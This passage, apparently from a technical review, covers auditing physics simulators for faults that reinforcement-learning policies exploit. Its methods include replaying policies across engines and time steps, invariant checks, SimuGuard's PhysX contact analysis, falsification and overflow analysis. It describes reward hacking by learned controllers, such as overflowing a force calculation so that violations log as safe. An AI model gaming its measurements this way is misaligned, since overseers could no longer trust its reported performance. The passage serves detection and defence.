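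Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, warns that a flow solver's numerical errors could mislead a policy. If the solver itself damps out swirling air, the control jets will seem more effective than they are. The damping also depends on the flow, so a policy could in principle steer the flow into patterns that the solver smooths away. Near the speed of sound, a policy might learn to control false oscillations of a shock wave. At hypersonic speeds, the solver may produce artificial heating that depends on how the grid lines up with the shock, and this heating could dominate the reward.

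These are warnings rather than measured cases. Jagtap writes that an agent "will find and exploit" any consistent numerical artefact that raises its reward, but cites a general AI safety paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, not a study of fluid flow. Jagtap gives no example of a policy whose gain researchers traced to a particular solver error. The cases from Sims, Cheney and the Open Ant make the prediction plausible. But high-speed flow simulations require so much computation that a policy may train for far fewer episodes than the hide-and-seek players did, which makes rare faults harder to find.

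Rescoring the same policy after correcting a specific solver error would be a convincing measurement. Jagtap recommends testing policies across different numerical schemes and levels of accuracy, and checking which sensors they rely on. A policy that depends on a sensor placed where the flow carries no useful information may be responding to an artefact.

Experiments could settle whether a controller exploits numerical error, but the reinforcement learning studies of shock waves, wing flutter and hypersonic engines that Jagtap reviews are numerical. In one exception, Zong and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a fast programmable chip connected to a real airflow at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, instead of a simulation. The policy learned in about ten seconds and increased the mixing of the air behind a step by 21.2%.

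## Auditing the simulator and replaying the policy

Few teams can train a controller in a real Mach 2 airflow, so most have to look for exploits in software. The simplest test is to rerun a trained policy, with its parameters unchanged, in an altered version of the simulator. If the return falls sharply, the policy may have relied on something the alteration removed.

### Rerunning the policy

A smaller time step reduces integration error, including the energy that explicit Euler adds to an oscillation. The policy should still act at its original rate, say 50 times a second, with more physics steps between actions, because a policy that acts more often is in effect a different controller. Higher precision, usually 64-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, raises the overflow limit from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ to 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ and shrinks rounding errors by a factor of about 500 million. It doesn't remove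 rounding that a programmer wrote in deliberately, such as billing energy to the nearest 0.01 kWh, and integers still wrap around unless the team widens them too. Switching to a second physics engine replaces both the collision code and the integration method, which covers more faults but makes the cause of a drop in the policy's score harder to find.

Rerunning a policy at several smaller time steps is more informative than rerunning it at one, because the trend can be used to estimate its return without time-step error. Suppose a policy earns an average of 120 points at a time step of 0.01 seconds, 70 at 0.005 and 45 at 0.0025. Each halving removes half as many points as the one before (50, then 25), which is the usual pattern for a simple method such as Euler integration. If the pattern continues, the return will settle at 45 − 25 = 20 points, so about 100 of the original 120 came from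 the coarse time step.

The test has a blind spot. Because the implemented return Ĵ is the intended return J plus an error Δ, two versions of the simulator, A and B, give

Ĵ_A(π) − Ĵ_B(π) = Δ_A(π) − Δ_B(π)

The intended return J cancels out, so the test only compares one version's error with the other's. A large fall can mean that A is too generous to the policy or that B is too harsh. A fault that adds the same amount to the score in both versions also cancels out, so the test cannot reveal it. The Q*bert bug would add the same amount in any two emulators.

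### Falls with ordinary causes

Success rates often drop sharply when a policy is run in a different physics engine, even when nobody has found an exploit. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots to imitate 14 recorded motions, and counted an attempt as a failure if the average error in body position ever exceeded half a metre. They then ran the policies in other physics engines, with friction, masses and motor settings matched as closely as possible. The table gives the success rates.

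| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

In six of the nine transfers to a new engine, the policies succeeded less than a third of the time. The engines handle contact and integrate motion differently, which alone could explain the failures.

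A single simulator setting can also make a policy fail. *SKooP* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, notes that Isaac Gym gives the motors' rotors no inertia by default, and that the policy fails in MuJoCo without rotor inertia. Once the rotors had a small inertia, none of the reported test runs in MuJoCo failed. *∇Mimic* (2026) found the cause of a smaller drop, in which humanoid policies scored 0.87 in the simulator they trained in and 0.75 in another. Turning on collisions between the robot's own body parts in the first simulator also lowered the score to 0.75, while changing the number of solver iterations had no measurable effect. The policies had learned with limbs that could pass through each other, which is a modelling choice rather than a bug.

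Policies can also transfer between physics engines almost perfectly. *UniLab* (2026) ran each trained policy in two engines and kept the reward weights from training, so that only the physics changed. Success stayed at 100% for walking, a dance and a wall flip, and dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run. If a team's policies normally transfer this well, a sudden collapse in success is worth investigating.

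The second engine also has errors, so adjusting it until the policy passes shows little about the policy. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that the same policy made a robot swing from side to side in Isaac Gym and slide its feet in MuJoCo. Changing MuJoCo's friction settings reduced the sliding, but the paper attributes this to unrealistic traction.

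Running a trusted controller, such as the one already in service, in both engines gives a useful comparison. If the new policy scores 100 points in the first engine and 30 in the second, and the trusted controller falls from 60 to 20, differences between the engines probably explain both drops. If the trusted controller falls only from 60 to 55, an exploit is more likely but not certain, because training may have fitted the new policy closely to legitimate details of the first engine.

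Returns also vary by chance. For example, the average of the Q*bert policy's 30 test runs has a standard error of about 79,000 points, so the average of another 30 runs on the same emulator could easily differ by 100,000 points.

In chaotic systems, even a change in the last binary digit eventually alters the whole trajectory. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) compares software releases of InvertedDoublePendulum, a task in which a cart balances two linked poles, by feeding them identical actions. In thirteen pairs of releases with the same physics, the results differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, about the size of one rounding error. The gap then grew tenfold every 32 steps. At that rate, it would reach 1 after about 500 steps. Engineers should therefore compare the first step when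 checking whether an update altered a simulator, and compare average returns over many episodes, rather than individual trajectories, when checking a policy.

Some teams train policies in several engines at once. Lei and colleagues' policies succeeded in 56% of attempts in MuJoCo after training in the other three engines, compared with 4% to 50% after training in only one. This should weaken exploits that work in only one engine, but it may not remove them, because a trick worth 900 points in one of three engines and nothing in the others is still worth 300 on average. Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators can come closer to reality than any single one. The proof assumes that real physics is closer to some mixture than to each simulator alone, which may not be true if all of them share a fault. An engine used in training also can't serve as an independent test,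 so at least one should be held back.

### Checking the simulator against physical laws

Checking a simulator's log against physical laws can expose a fault even when a second simulator shares it. Suppose a 10,000 kg aircraft slows from 70 to 68.75 metres per second in one step of 62.5 milliseconds. Its deceleration is 20 metres per second squared, so the net force on it must be about 200 kN. If the log records zero braking force, an engineer can tell that the simulator or the logging code is wrong without knowing where the overflow happened.

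The deceleration compared with the logged force has to be calculated from logged speeds or positions. Many simulators calculate acceleration by dividing force by mass, so comparing the force with the simulator's own acceleration would only check that division. The comparison still misses a force wrongly computed as zero if the simulator also uses that zero to calculate the motion, because the aircraft then does not slow down and the force and deceleration agree. A correct check on stopping distance would catch that case. The comparison should raise an alarm unless the mismatch is within tolerance, so that a NaN also triggers it.

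Energy provides a similar check. A robot's combined kinetic and gravitational potential energy cannot rise by more than its motors and any springs supply. Logging the energy gained and the energy supplied would have exposed Sims's twitching swimmers, and could show whether the cartwheeling cheetah gained some of its speed from integration error. The calculation must include energy stored in simulated contacts, or every bounce will look like a violation.

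Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael automate such checks using polynomial invariants, which are polynomials in the observed quantities that must stay zero or constant under the laws of physics. One of their examples is Acrobot, a double pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. The policy observes each angle θ as cos θ and sin θ, so cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 must always be zero. When the motor is off and there is no friction, the pendulum's energy must also stay constant.

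Their method first screens the simulator for broken relations. For a polynomial p that should be zero, it computes

r = RMS(p(x)) / RMS(‖x‖^d)

where x is the observation, d is the degree of the polynomial and RMS is the root mean square over the data. The denominator stops a relation from looking worse merely because it involves large velocities. For energy, the numerator is instead the standard deviation along each trajectory. A statistical test then compares these values with those from a healthy simulator and names the relation that broke.

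A further step, attribution, tries to identify which physical constant in the simulator is wrong. The method searches the faulty simulator's trajectories for the polynomial that changes least over time. Without a correction, this search would find only variants of the identity cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, such as the identity multiplied by a velocity, so the method first removes these algebraically. It then compares the result with the textbook formula for energy, varying one physical parameter at a time. If only a mass of 1.3 fits and the specification gives 1.0, the fault is in the mass. If no single parameter fits, the method reports that.

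Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested this on fifteen faults they put into Acrobot and Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. The faults included wrong masses, a missing term in the equations of motion and swapped observations. With noise-free data, screening located all fifteen, and attribution identified the right parameter in all seven cases where a parameter was wrong. With slight measurement noise (a standard deviation of 0.001), screening located twelve faults and attribution succeeded in two cases, so attribution suits simulators better than recordings from hardware. A standard statistical test located fourteen faults when given the same residuals. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the list of physical relations to check, and a team could get much of it with simpler statistics.

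The method failed on Acrobot at the 0.2-second time step set in Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments. At that step, integration error alone changes the energy by about 0.36%, which prevented screening from locating even a 30% error in a mass or length. Cutting the step to 0.05 seconds reduced the energy error about 850-fold, and screening then located parameter errors as small as 0.1%. A coarse time step can therefore hide other faults, and it is itself a fault that a policy might exploit.

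Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared 350 pairs of software releases across eleven environments and found no changes in the physics. They did find an inconsistency in Reacher by checking the physical relations. Comparing releases could not have shown it because every version they tested had it. The environment reads the joint angles after the simulator's update but takes the fingertip position from a calculation made partway through that update. The mismatch is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect results, and one extra function call removes it.

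These checks cover few of the known exploits. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that hop or run, the method found no simple polynomial invariants, and it does not yet handle movement with frequent ground contact. Such movement produced many of the exploits that depend on time steps and collisions. None of the fifteen faults came from a policy that had learned to exploit it. A simulator can also satisfy every listed relation and still be wrong.

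### SimuGuard and a false contact in PhysX

Contact faults may last a single physics step, so finding them requires a detailed record. Simulated robot benchmarks often check only the final positions of objects. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes this method in its survey of ways to score robot policies. If a can ends up on the floor, such a check cannot show whether the robot dropped it or a contact fault threw it.

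*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SimuGuard, a tool for telling simulator failures from policy failures. It records motor commands, contacts, positions and speeds at every physics step, and looks for objects that start moving suddenly at a contact. With a physics step of 4 milliseconds, an object becomes a candidate if it has just touched something, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. It must then travel at least 4 cm and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.

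SimuGuard next removes events that gravity can explain. An object that falls a height z reaches a speed of √(2gz), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the tool keeps an event only if the object's peak speed is more than 1.5 times that. After a fall of 10 cm, for example, the object would have to exceed about 2.1 metres per second. The last stage removes events in which the robot moved the object indirectly, such as by pushing a basket with bread inside. Zhou and colleagues call each remaining event a contact artifact.

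SimuGuard can also replay a recorded episode so that every number matches. It has to rebuild the scene and repeat all the motor commands from the beginning, because PhysX, the physics engine in several of the benchmarks, cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching. On LIBERO, a benchmark that uses MuJoCo, all 400 replays were exact. When the tool left out a starting estimate that the contact solver carries from one step to the next, none of 33 replays were exact.

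Exact replay allows a controlled experiment. SimuGuard repeats the episode up to 0.1 seconds before the first artifact and then changes one setting, such as the maximum speed at which PhysX separates overlapping objects. Everything before the change is identical, so any difference afterwards comes from the change. The timing of the change matters because small early differences can lead to a different episode. This happened on a task in which the robot places a can in a basket, where limiting the separation speed from the first step turned two failures into successes even though neither failure contained an artifact.

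Zhou and colleagues applied the tool to LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video together with robot actions, on RoboTwin 2.0. Five of the benchmark's 50 tasks involve placing objects in thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 of 260 episodes on these five tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artifact. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures contained one. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way.

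In one episode, a can drifting at 0.2 metres per second inside the basket was moving at 22 metres per second one step later. The cause was a false contact. PhysX splits objects into convex pieces and estimates the distance between two pieces with the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm. The algorithm builds a small shape, such as a triangle, in which each corner represents a pair of points, one on each piece, and refines it until it finds the closest pair. A triangle with almost no area causes numerical trouble, so PhysX 5.3.1 rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c if

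|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The number 2⁻²³, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, measures the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic, but the left side is four times the square of an area. For a right-angled triangle with two equal sides of length L, it equals L⁴, so PhysX rejects the triangle whenever L is below about 1.9 cm. Measured in millimetres, the same triangle would have passed easily.

Small pieces of a basket wall produce many such triangles. After rejecting one, the algorithm can stop at points that are not the closest pair. PhysX may then choose a face on the wrong side of a piece and report an overlap equal to the real gap plus the piece's thickness. In the traced episodes, the pieces were typically 15 mm apart and the reported overlap was typically about 21.5 mm. PhysX removes an overlap within one 4-millisecond step, so removing 21.5 mm takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second.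 A shorter time step would not necessarily help, because removing the same overlap in 1 millisecond would take 21.5 metres per second.

PhysX 5.4.0 uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶, which lowers the limit on L to about 0.35 mm. When the researchers changed only this constant in the older version, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, up from 89. The artifacts disappeared. A second model, HyVLA, improved from 179 to 196 successes in 200 episodes. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's result barely changed (721 of 780 before and 719 after), so the smaller threshold did not make the benchmark easier in general.

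The artifacts mostly harmed the policies, so the study shows how to detect a simulator fault rather than how a policy exploits one. An artifact in a failed episode did not always cause the failure. When Zhou and colleagues replayed LingBot-VA's 40 failures with a limit on the separation speed, only 21 became successes. Another 19 episodes succeeded despite containing an artifact, and 10 of those became failures under the same limit. Sometimes a thrown can lands back in the basket, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same success check could in principle learn to make that happen.

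*Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies to operate simulated objects with moving parts, such as a bag with a handle. It found that the policies could succeed by exploiting simulator artifacts, even when the motion was physically implausible.

SimuGuard would need changes to catch many such exploits. It monitors the objects that a robot handles, so it could miss a robot that uses false contacts to propel its own body, as the jittering Open Ant did. It also detects sudden jumps, so a policy that gains 1% more energy at every step might never cross its thresholds. Its flags also need human review. Engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events on the can task to be physically implausible, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags they checked were real artifacts.

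### Learned simulators

A simulator that is itself a neural network has no collision code to inspect, and its errors tend to occur where it lacked training data. In an early case, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to stop simulated monsters from shooting and to put out their fireballs. *World Models* (2018) also measured how much these tricks inflated the score. The controller had only 1,088 parameters, and an evolution strategy trained it to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. The researchers varied the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness the learned simulator adds to its predictions.

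| Temperature | Average survival in the learned simulator | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost the maximum in the learned simulator but did slightly worse in the real game than a policy of random actions, which survived 210 steps on average. The simulated monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made the simulator's errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the task too hard to learn well. The team could identify the best temperature only by testing each controller in the real game.

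*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, a November 2026 audit involving the ANYmal D robot, found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where some policies almost never fell in the learned simulators but always fell in MuJoCo. Three of these policies earned returns of 3.79 to 5.13 in the simulators they were trained in. A policy trained in the original developers' simulator earned only 2.07 in that simulator but fell in just 10% of the MuJoCo episodes. The failing policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' walking policy had. Even when given the true motion leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

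In these simulators, a score combining checks of physical consistency did no better than chance at detecting badly wrong predictions. One check tested whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied. The score performed poorly because a wrong prediction can still be consistent with itself.

Better predictions did not reliably produce better policies. The audit used 18 copies of the developers' simulator, each trained a little further on data from MuJoCo. All 18 predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Running the developers' walking policy inside each simulator was a better guide. Ranking the simulators by how well that policy followed its speed commands gave much the same order as ranking them by how well the policies later trained in them performed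 (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match).

This test requires a policy that already walks, which a team building its first controller may not have. All the simulators compared were also derived from the one in which the developers' policy worked, so the test may have measured only how much each differed from the original.

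## Searching for inputs that make the system fail

Falsification searches automatically for new situations in which the system violates a stated requirement, whereas replaying a policy tests it only in situations that someone chose. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and a program scores each simulated run by how close it came to violating the requirement. An optimiser then changes the inputs to push the score below zero, which indicates a violation.

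### Turning a requirement into a score

Many falsification tools use signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time. "The cable force never exceeds 360 kN" becomes "always, from the start of the landing to the end, F(t) ≤ 360", where F(t) is the force in kilonewtons at time t. Each formula has a robustness score, which is positive if a run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For F(t) ≤ 360, the score at any moment is the margin, 360 − F(t). "Always" takes the smallest margin over the whole period:

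ρ = min over t of (360 − F(t))

"Eventually" takes the largest value instead, and joining two requirements with "and" takes the smaller of their scores.

Suppose a simulated aircraft lands at 70 metres per second and the force peaks at 340 kN, which scores 20. At 75 metres per second the peak is 352 kN and the score is 8. Because the score fell, the optimiser tries an even faster landing. At 80 metres per second the peak is 365 kN and the score is −5, which is a violation. A pass-or-fail result would not have shown that the second landing was closer to failing than the first.

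*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a requirement of the same form, that a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Ten numbers describe each test, seven for the throttle and three for the brake. Full throttle at only the first three points gives a top speed of 119.6 and a score of about 0.4, while full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and about −0.2.

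Differences in units can distort the search when a formula combines several requirements. If the force must stay below 360 kN and the deceleration below 2.8 g, a landing that peaks at 340 kN and 1 g has margins of 20 and 1.8. The combined score is the smaller margin, 1.8, so it does not change as the force rises until the force is within 1.8 kN of its limit. Dividing each margin by its limit gives about 0.06 and 0.64, so the force then determines the score.

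### When the measurement is wrong

If an overflow makes the simulator log every force as zero, the score is 360, which is the safest possible score because the force cannot be negative. A true force of 5,000 kN should have scored −4,640. Because the optimiser searches for low scores, it will move away from the landings that trigger the fault.

The search might still catch a violent controller if the force rises gradually with landing speed, because some test may then produce a force between 360 kN and the point of overflow, which gives a negative score. If the policy has learned to overflow the calculation on every landing, every test scores 360 and the search finds no failure.

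NaN can hide a violation too, because the test "score < 0" is false when the score is NaN.

One remedy is to base the score on an independent measurement of force. In a simulator, the force could be calculated from the aircraft's logged positions, with a requirement on stopping distance as a backup. On a test rig, it could be measured by a cable force sensor that shares no code with the controller.

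A test can also count any overflow, NaN or infinity as a failure, regardless of the logged force. Checking the floating-point flags slows a program down, but the slowdown is usually acceptable in a test. Integer wraparound doesn't set these flags, so engineers have to compile the test version with extra checks on integer arithmetic.

A fixed penalty for overflow doesn't tell the optimiser whether it is getting closer to one. A better score measures the remaining headroom. For a quantity q that the controller stores as a signed 32-bit integer, the test can calculate q separately in 64 bits and use

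ρ = 2,147,483,647 − |q|

This score falls steadily as q approaches the limit, so the optimiser searches directly for the overflow. Engineers must apply the score to intermediate results as well as final ones, and must know which intermediate results matter.

Tools for testing trained policies have a related weakness: they usually search for episodes in which the policy fails, so they miss exploits that the simulator records as successes. *DreamTest* (2026), for example, trains a model to predict which starting configurations will make a policy fail. A search algorithm picks the most promising ones, and the simulator checks them.

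### How well falsifiers work

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares falsification tools on shared models of cars, aircraft and other systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight entries. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows results for the car's speed-limit requirement when the throttle and brake could change only at fixed intervals.

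| Tool | Search method | Attempts that found a violation | Average simulations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Random sampling | 0 of 10 | – |
| ARIsTEO | Fast approximate model of the system | 0 of 10 | – |
| ATheNA | Robustness plus a hand-written score | 0 of 10 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 5 of 10 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over parts of the formula | 8 of 10 | 473 |
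| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro | Language model | 10 of 10 | 1 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ψ-TaLiRo, which spread its 1,500 simulations over all the requirements for the car. Khandait and colleagues declare no overall winner, partly because several teams did not attempt every requirement.

The language model probably succeeded at once because its prompt named the signals, and anyone who knows what a throttle does would try pressing it fully. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with a small language model and their own falsifier. When the inputs were unnamed, the search needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one attempt out of ten. When the prompt included the names and the requirement, the search succeeded every time and needed 1.4 simulations on average.

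Knowing what the signals mean helps less when the score gives little guidance. For a requirement about how long the car stays in fourth gear, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 48. Gears are whole numbers, so the score can stay constant over a wide range of inputs and then jump. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute their own tool's failure on two of the four gear requirements to these plateaus. An arithmetic fault can produce the same pattern, with the score staying flat until a number crosses its limit.

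The competition also shows that failing to find a violation can be weak evidence that none exists. One requirement is that the pressure in a steam condenser must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. No tool that reported a result in 2026 found a violation. But in 2025, a tool called FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, found one in each of its ten attempts, after an average of 45 simulations.

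Part-X estimates what share of all inputs would cause a violation. For the condenser, in the version with freely chosen input signals, its upper bound on that share rounded to zero. Failing inputs may be that rare, but a trained policy does not choose its actions at random, and it could stay entirely in a region that random sampling would almost never reach.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, whereas a falsifier may report one that requires a very improbable storm. The method treats the system's surroundings as an opponent, trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses disturbances such as gusts of wind or sensor noise at each time step. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the usual design, in which the reward is higher for likelier disturbances and is reduced by a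 "miss distance" if the run ends without a failure.

If each disturbance x_t has probability p(x_t), and the chances at different steps are independent, the total reward can be written as

G = Σ log p(x_t) − d

where d is the miss distance, or zero if the system failed. Suppose an aircraft brake fails after three strong gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or after one extreme gust with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The first route scores log(0.001), or about −6.9, and the second about −11.5. The opponent learns to produce the three gusts.

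Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near misses and reported them to the development team. Their algorithm steered each run by choosing the random number generator's seeds, so it did not need access to the simulator's internal state.

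Because the search favors likely failures, a common failure in strong wind will outrank an overflow that needs an unusual combination of readings, and the search may never report the overflow. The method also relies on the simulator to detect failures. If the simulator wrongly records the excessive force as zero, the opponent gets no reward for causing it.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which runs two simulators in parallel and searches for cases where a new system fails but an older one does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. The same method could be used to audit a simulator by running one policy at two different time steps and searching for the disturbances that make the results differ most.

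### Fuzzing and boundary values

Coverage-guided fuzzing searches for inputs that make a program run code it has not run before. The fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, changes them at random and records which branches of the code each one reaches. It keeps any input that reaches a new branch and changes it further. It reports inputs that crash the program or trigger a built-in check. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that software tests often take little computation, whereas each falsification test may require a simulation that takes much more. A fuzzer can therefore try far more inputs.

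Code coverage is a poor guide to arithmetic faults. The same instruction, "total = a + b", runs whether or not the sum overflows, so a test with 1 + 1 already covers it. Compiler checks can add code that runs only when the sum overflows, which gives the fuzzer a new branch to reach.

Even strong automatic test generators leave much code untested. In the Test-Comp (2026) results, the best tool for C programs scored 1,486 out of 1,895 on tasks that required a test to trigger an error, and 8,237 out of 14,322 on tasks that measured branch coverage.

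Boundary-value tests need no search algorithm. An engineer lists the points where behaviour should change and tests values at each point and on either side of it. For the brake, the test values include forces of 359, 360 and 361 kN, and the lightest and heaviest aircraft. They include 32,767 and 32,768 for a signed 16-bit integer, and zero, infinity and NaN for a floating-point number.

Testing only the ends of an input range can miss an overflow. Suppose a brake controller accepts speeds from 30 to 100 metres per second, stores them in millimetres per second and squares them in a signed 32-bit integer. At 30 metres per second, the result is correct. At 100, the true square is 10 billion, which wraps around to 1,410,065,408, a plausible positive number that corresponds to about 37.6 metres per second. A test that checks only for negative results at these two speeds will pass. The calculation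 first goes wrong at 46.341 metres per second, where the square wraps around to a negative number. An engineer would test that speed only after working out where the square overflows.

### Learned agents as testers

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to search for faults deliberately. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) used it at the games company Electronic Arts to test the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. They trained a simulated forward to score using the same kinds of controls as human players. To keep it from relying on superhuman reactions, they let it act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements.

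Ordinary training repeatedly exposed the same two weaknesses. In 20 independent runs, the forward settled on one shot nine times and another eleven times. Developers would have had to fix both weaknesses before another run was likely to reveal a new one.

The researchers therefore trained a series of agents and withheld the reward for strategies that earlier agents had found. A goal earned no reward if the player used the same type of shot from within two metres of an earlier strategy's average position. One experiment trained 30 agents in 48 hours, and 19 of them found a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

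The forward also learned to score without shooting. The researchers had not expected this, and their software did not record it as a strategy. A person still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey. Most of the exploits probably took advantage of weaknesses in the goalkeeper's tactics rather than arithmetic errors, but researchers could also use the method of withholding rewards to look for several faults in a physics simulator.

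In other systems, an agent explores and a separate rule, which software testers call an oracle, detects faults. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, which combines evolutionary search with reinforcement learning to make progress in a game while exploring widely. Wuji's developers studied 1,349 real bugs to design four oracles. In tests that included two commercial games, Wuji found three new bugs that the games' developers confirmed.

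*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) uses a second language model as the oracle. The first model plays a game without seeing the code and reports anything that looks wrong. The second reads the code and a list of planted bugs, then classifies each report as a planted bug, an unplanned bug or a false alarm. A simulator audit could also use a separate checker, because a policy's reward is a poor indicator of whether the policy has exploited a flaw in the simulator.

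### Training as a bug finder

According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt's brake experiment led to ideas about using evolution to find bugs and clarify requirements. Later writers recognised these ideas as important early work in search-based software engineering, which uses optimisation for tasks such as generating tests. On this view, a policy that exploits a simulator helps to debug it.

Training has an advantage over random testing because it concentrates on the faults that raise the reward, which later policies are most likely to exploit. But it is less likely to find a fault that lowers the reward or leaves it unchanged, even if that fault would be dangerous on the real machine. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) makes a similar point about games, where an agent that plays well may not be good at finding bugs.

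An exploit's disappearance also doesn't prove that a repair worked. Fuchs and colleagues ran their method from two random starting points, and each run found strategies that the other missed. Replaying the old policy is not conclusive either, because a small change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make the policy fail without removing the weakness. Testers still had to reproduce the old strategy by hand. For an arithmetic fault, engineers can save the exact numbers that caused the overflow and test the repaired calculation on them directly.

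Random testing can at least bound the failure rate. If 3,000 randomly chosen landings all pass, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.1% of landings chosen in the same way would fail, because at a 0.1% failure rate the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bound does not apply to a policy trained afterwards, which may produce very different landings. If an optimiser finds no failures, that result on its own supports no such bound, because the optimiser does not sample at random and may have become stuck.

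### False failures

A falsifier is an optimiser, so it can exploit the simulator too. If the requirement is that a can must stay in its basket, a search could easily settle on the false contacts in PhysX that threw cans out at high speed. The engineers might then retrain a good policy to avoid a danger that does not exist. Before retraining, they should repeat the failing run with a smaller time step or another physics engine, and then on hardware if it is safe.

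ARIsTEO has a similar safeguard. It searches a fast approximation of the system for failures, then checks each one on the original model. If a failure does not recur, the tool uses the result to improve the approximation. A team could also use false failures to improve its simulator, since each one points to a fault that a policy might exploit in later training.

The checking software can also give wrong results. One ARCH-COMP requirement applied only when the throttle angle was below 61.2 degrees. The organisers' checker rejected some submitted violations because the recorded angle was exactly 61.2. The angle had been slightly lower in the original tests, but the file format stored too few digits and rounded it up.

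## Proving that code cannot overflow or lose precision

Testing covers only the inputs that a person or an algorithm tries. Static analysis examines the code without running it and accounts for all possible inputs. It can prove that no sequence of sensor readings makes a calculation overflow, or identify the line where an overflow might happen.

### Carrying intervals through a program

Abstract interpretation replaces the exact value of each variable with a simple description of all the values it could have. The simplest description is an interval. Suppose a program calculates the average force that will stop an aircraft, F = mv²/2d. The mass m is between 4,000 and 25,000 kg and the speed v between 30 and 100 metres per second. The program stores the stopping distance in tenths of a metre, as a whole number D between 2,000 and 3,350, so it has to multiply the top of the fraction by 10. All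 its variables are signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The analyser works out the range of each result from the ranges before it:

| Calculation | Smallest result | Largest result |
|---|---|---|
| a = v × v | 900 | 10,000 |
| b = m × a | 3.6 million | 250 million |
| c = 10 × b | 36 million | 2.5 billion |

The last result can exceed the limit, so the analyser reports a possible overflow. In practice 2.5 billion usually wraps around to about −1.79 billion. Dividing that by 2D, where D is 2,000, gives a force of about −449 kN, which passes any check for forces that are too large.

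This alarm may be false. The specification for Feldt's aircraft brake allowed at most 88.1 million joules of energy. Since energy is ½mv², b can't exceed twice that, or 176.2 million, for a permitted aircraft, and ten times b still fits in 32 bits. The analyser tracked mass and speed separately, so it included an aircraft with both the maximum mass and the maximum speed, which the specification rules out. Its ranges contain every value that can occur and usually some that can't, which is called over-approximation. This makes the method sound, meaning that it never classifies an unsafe program as safe, but it also causes false alarms.

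An engineer could remove this alarm by adding a line that rejects any landing with b above 176.2 million. The analyser would then narrow the range of b, and c would reach at most 1.762 billion. The check would also protect the program from a faulty speed sensor.

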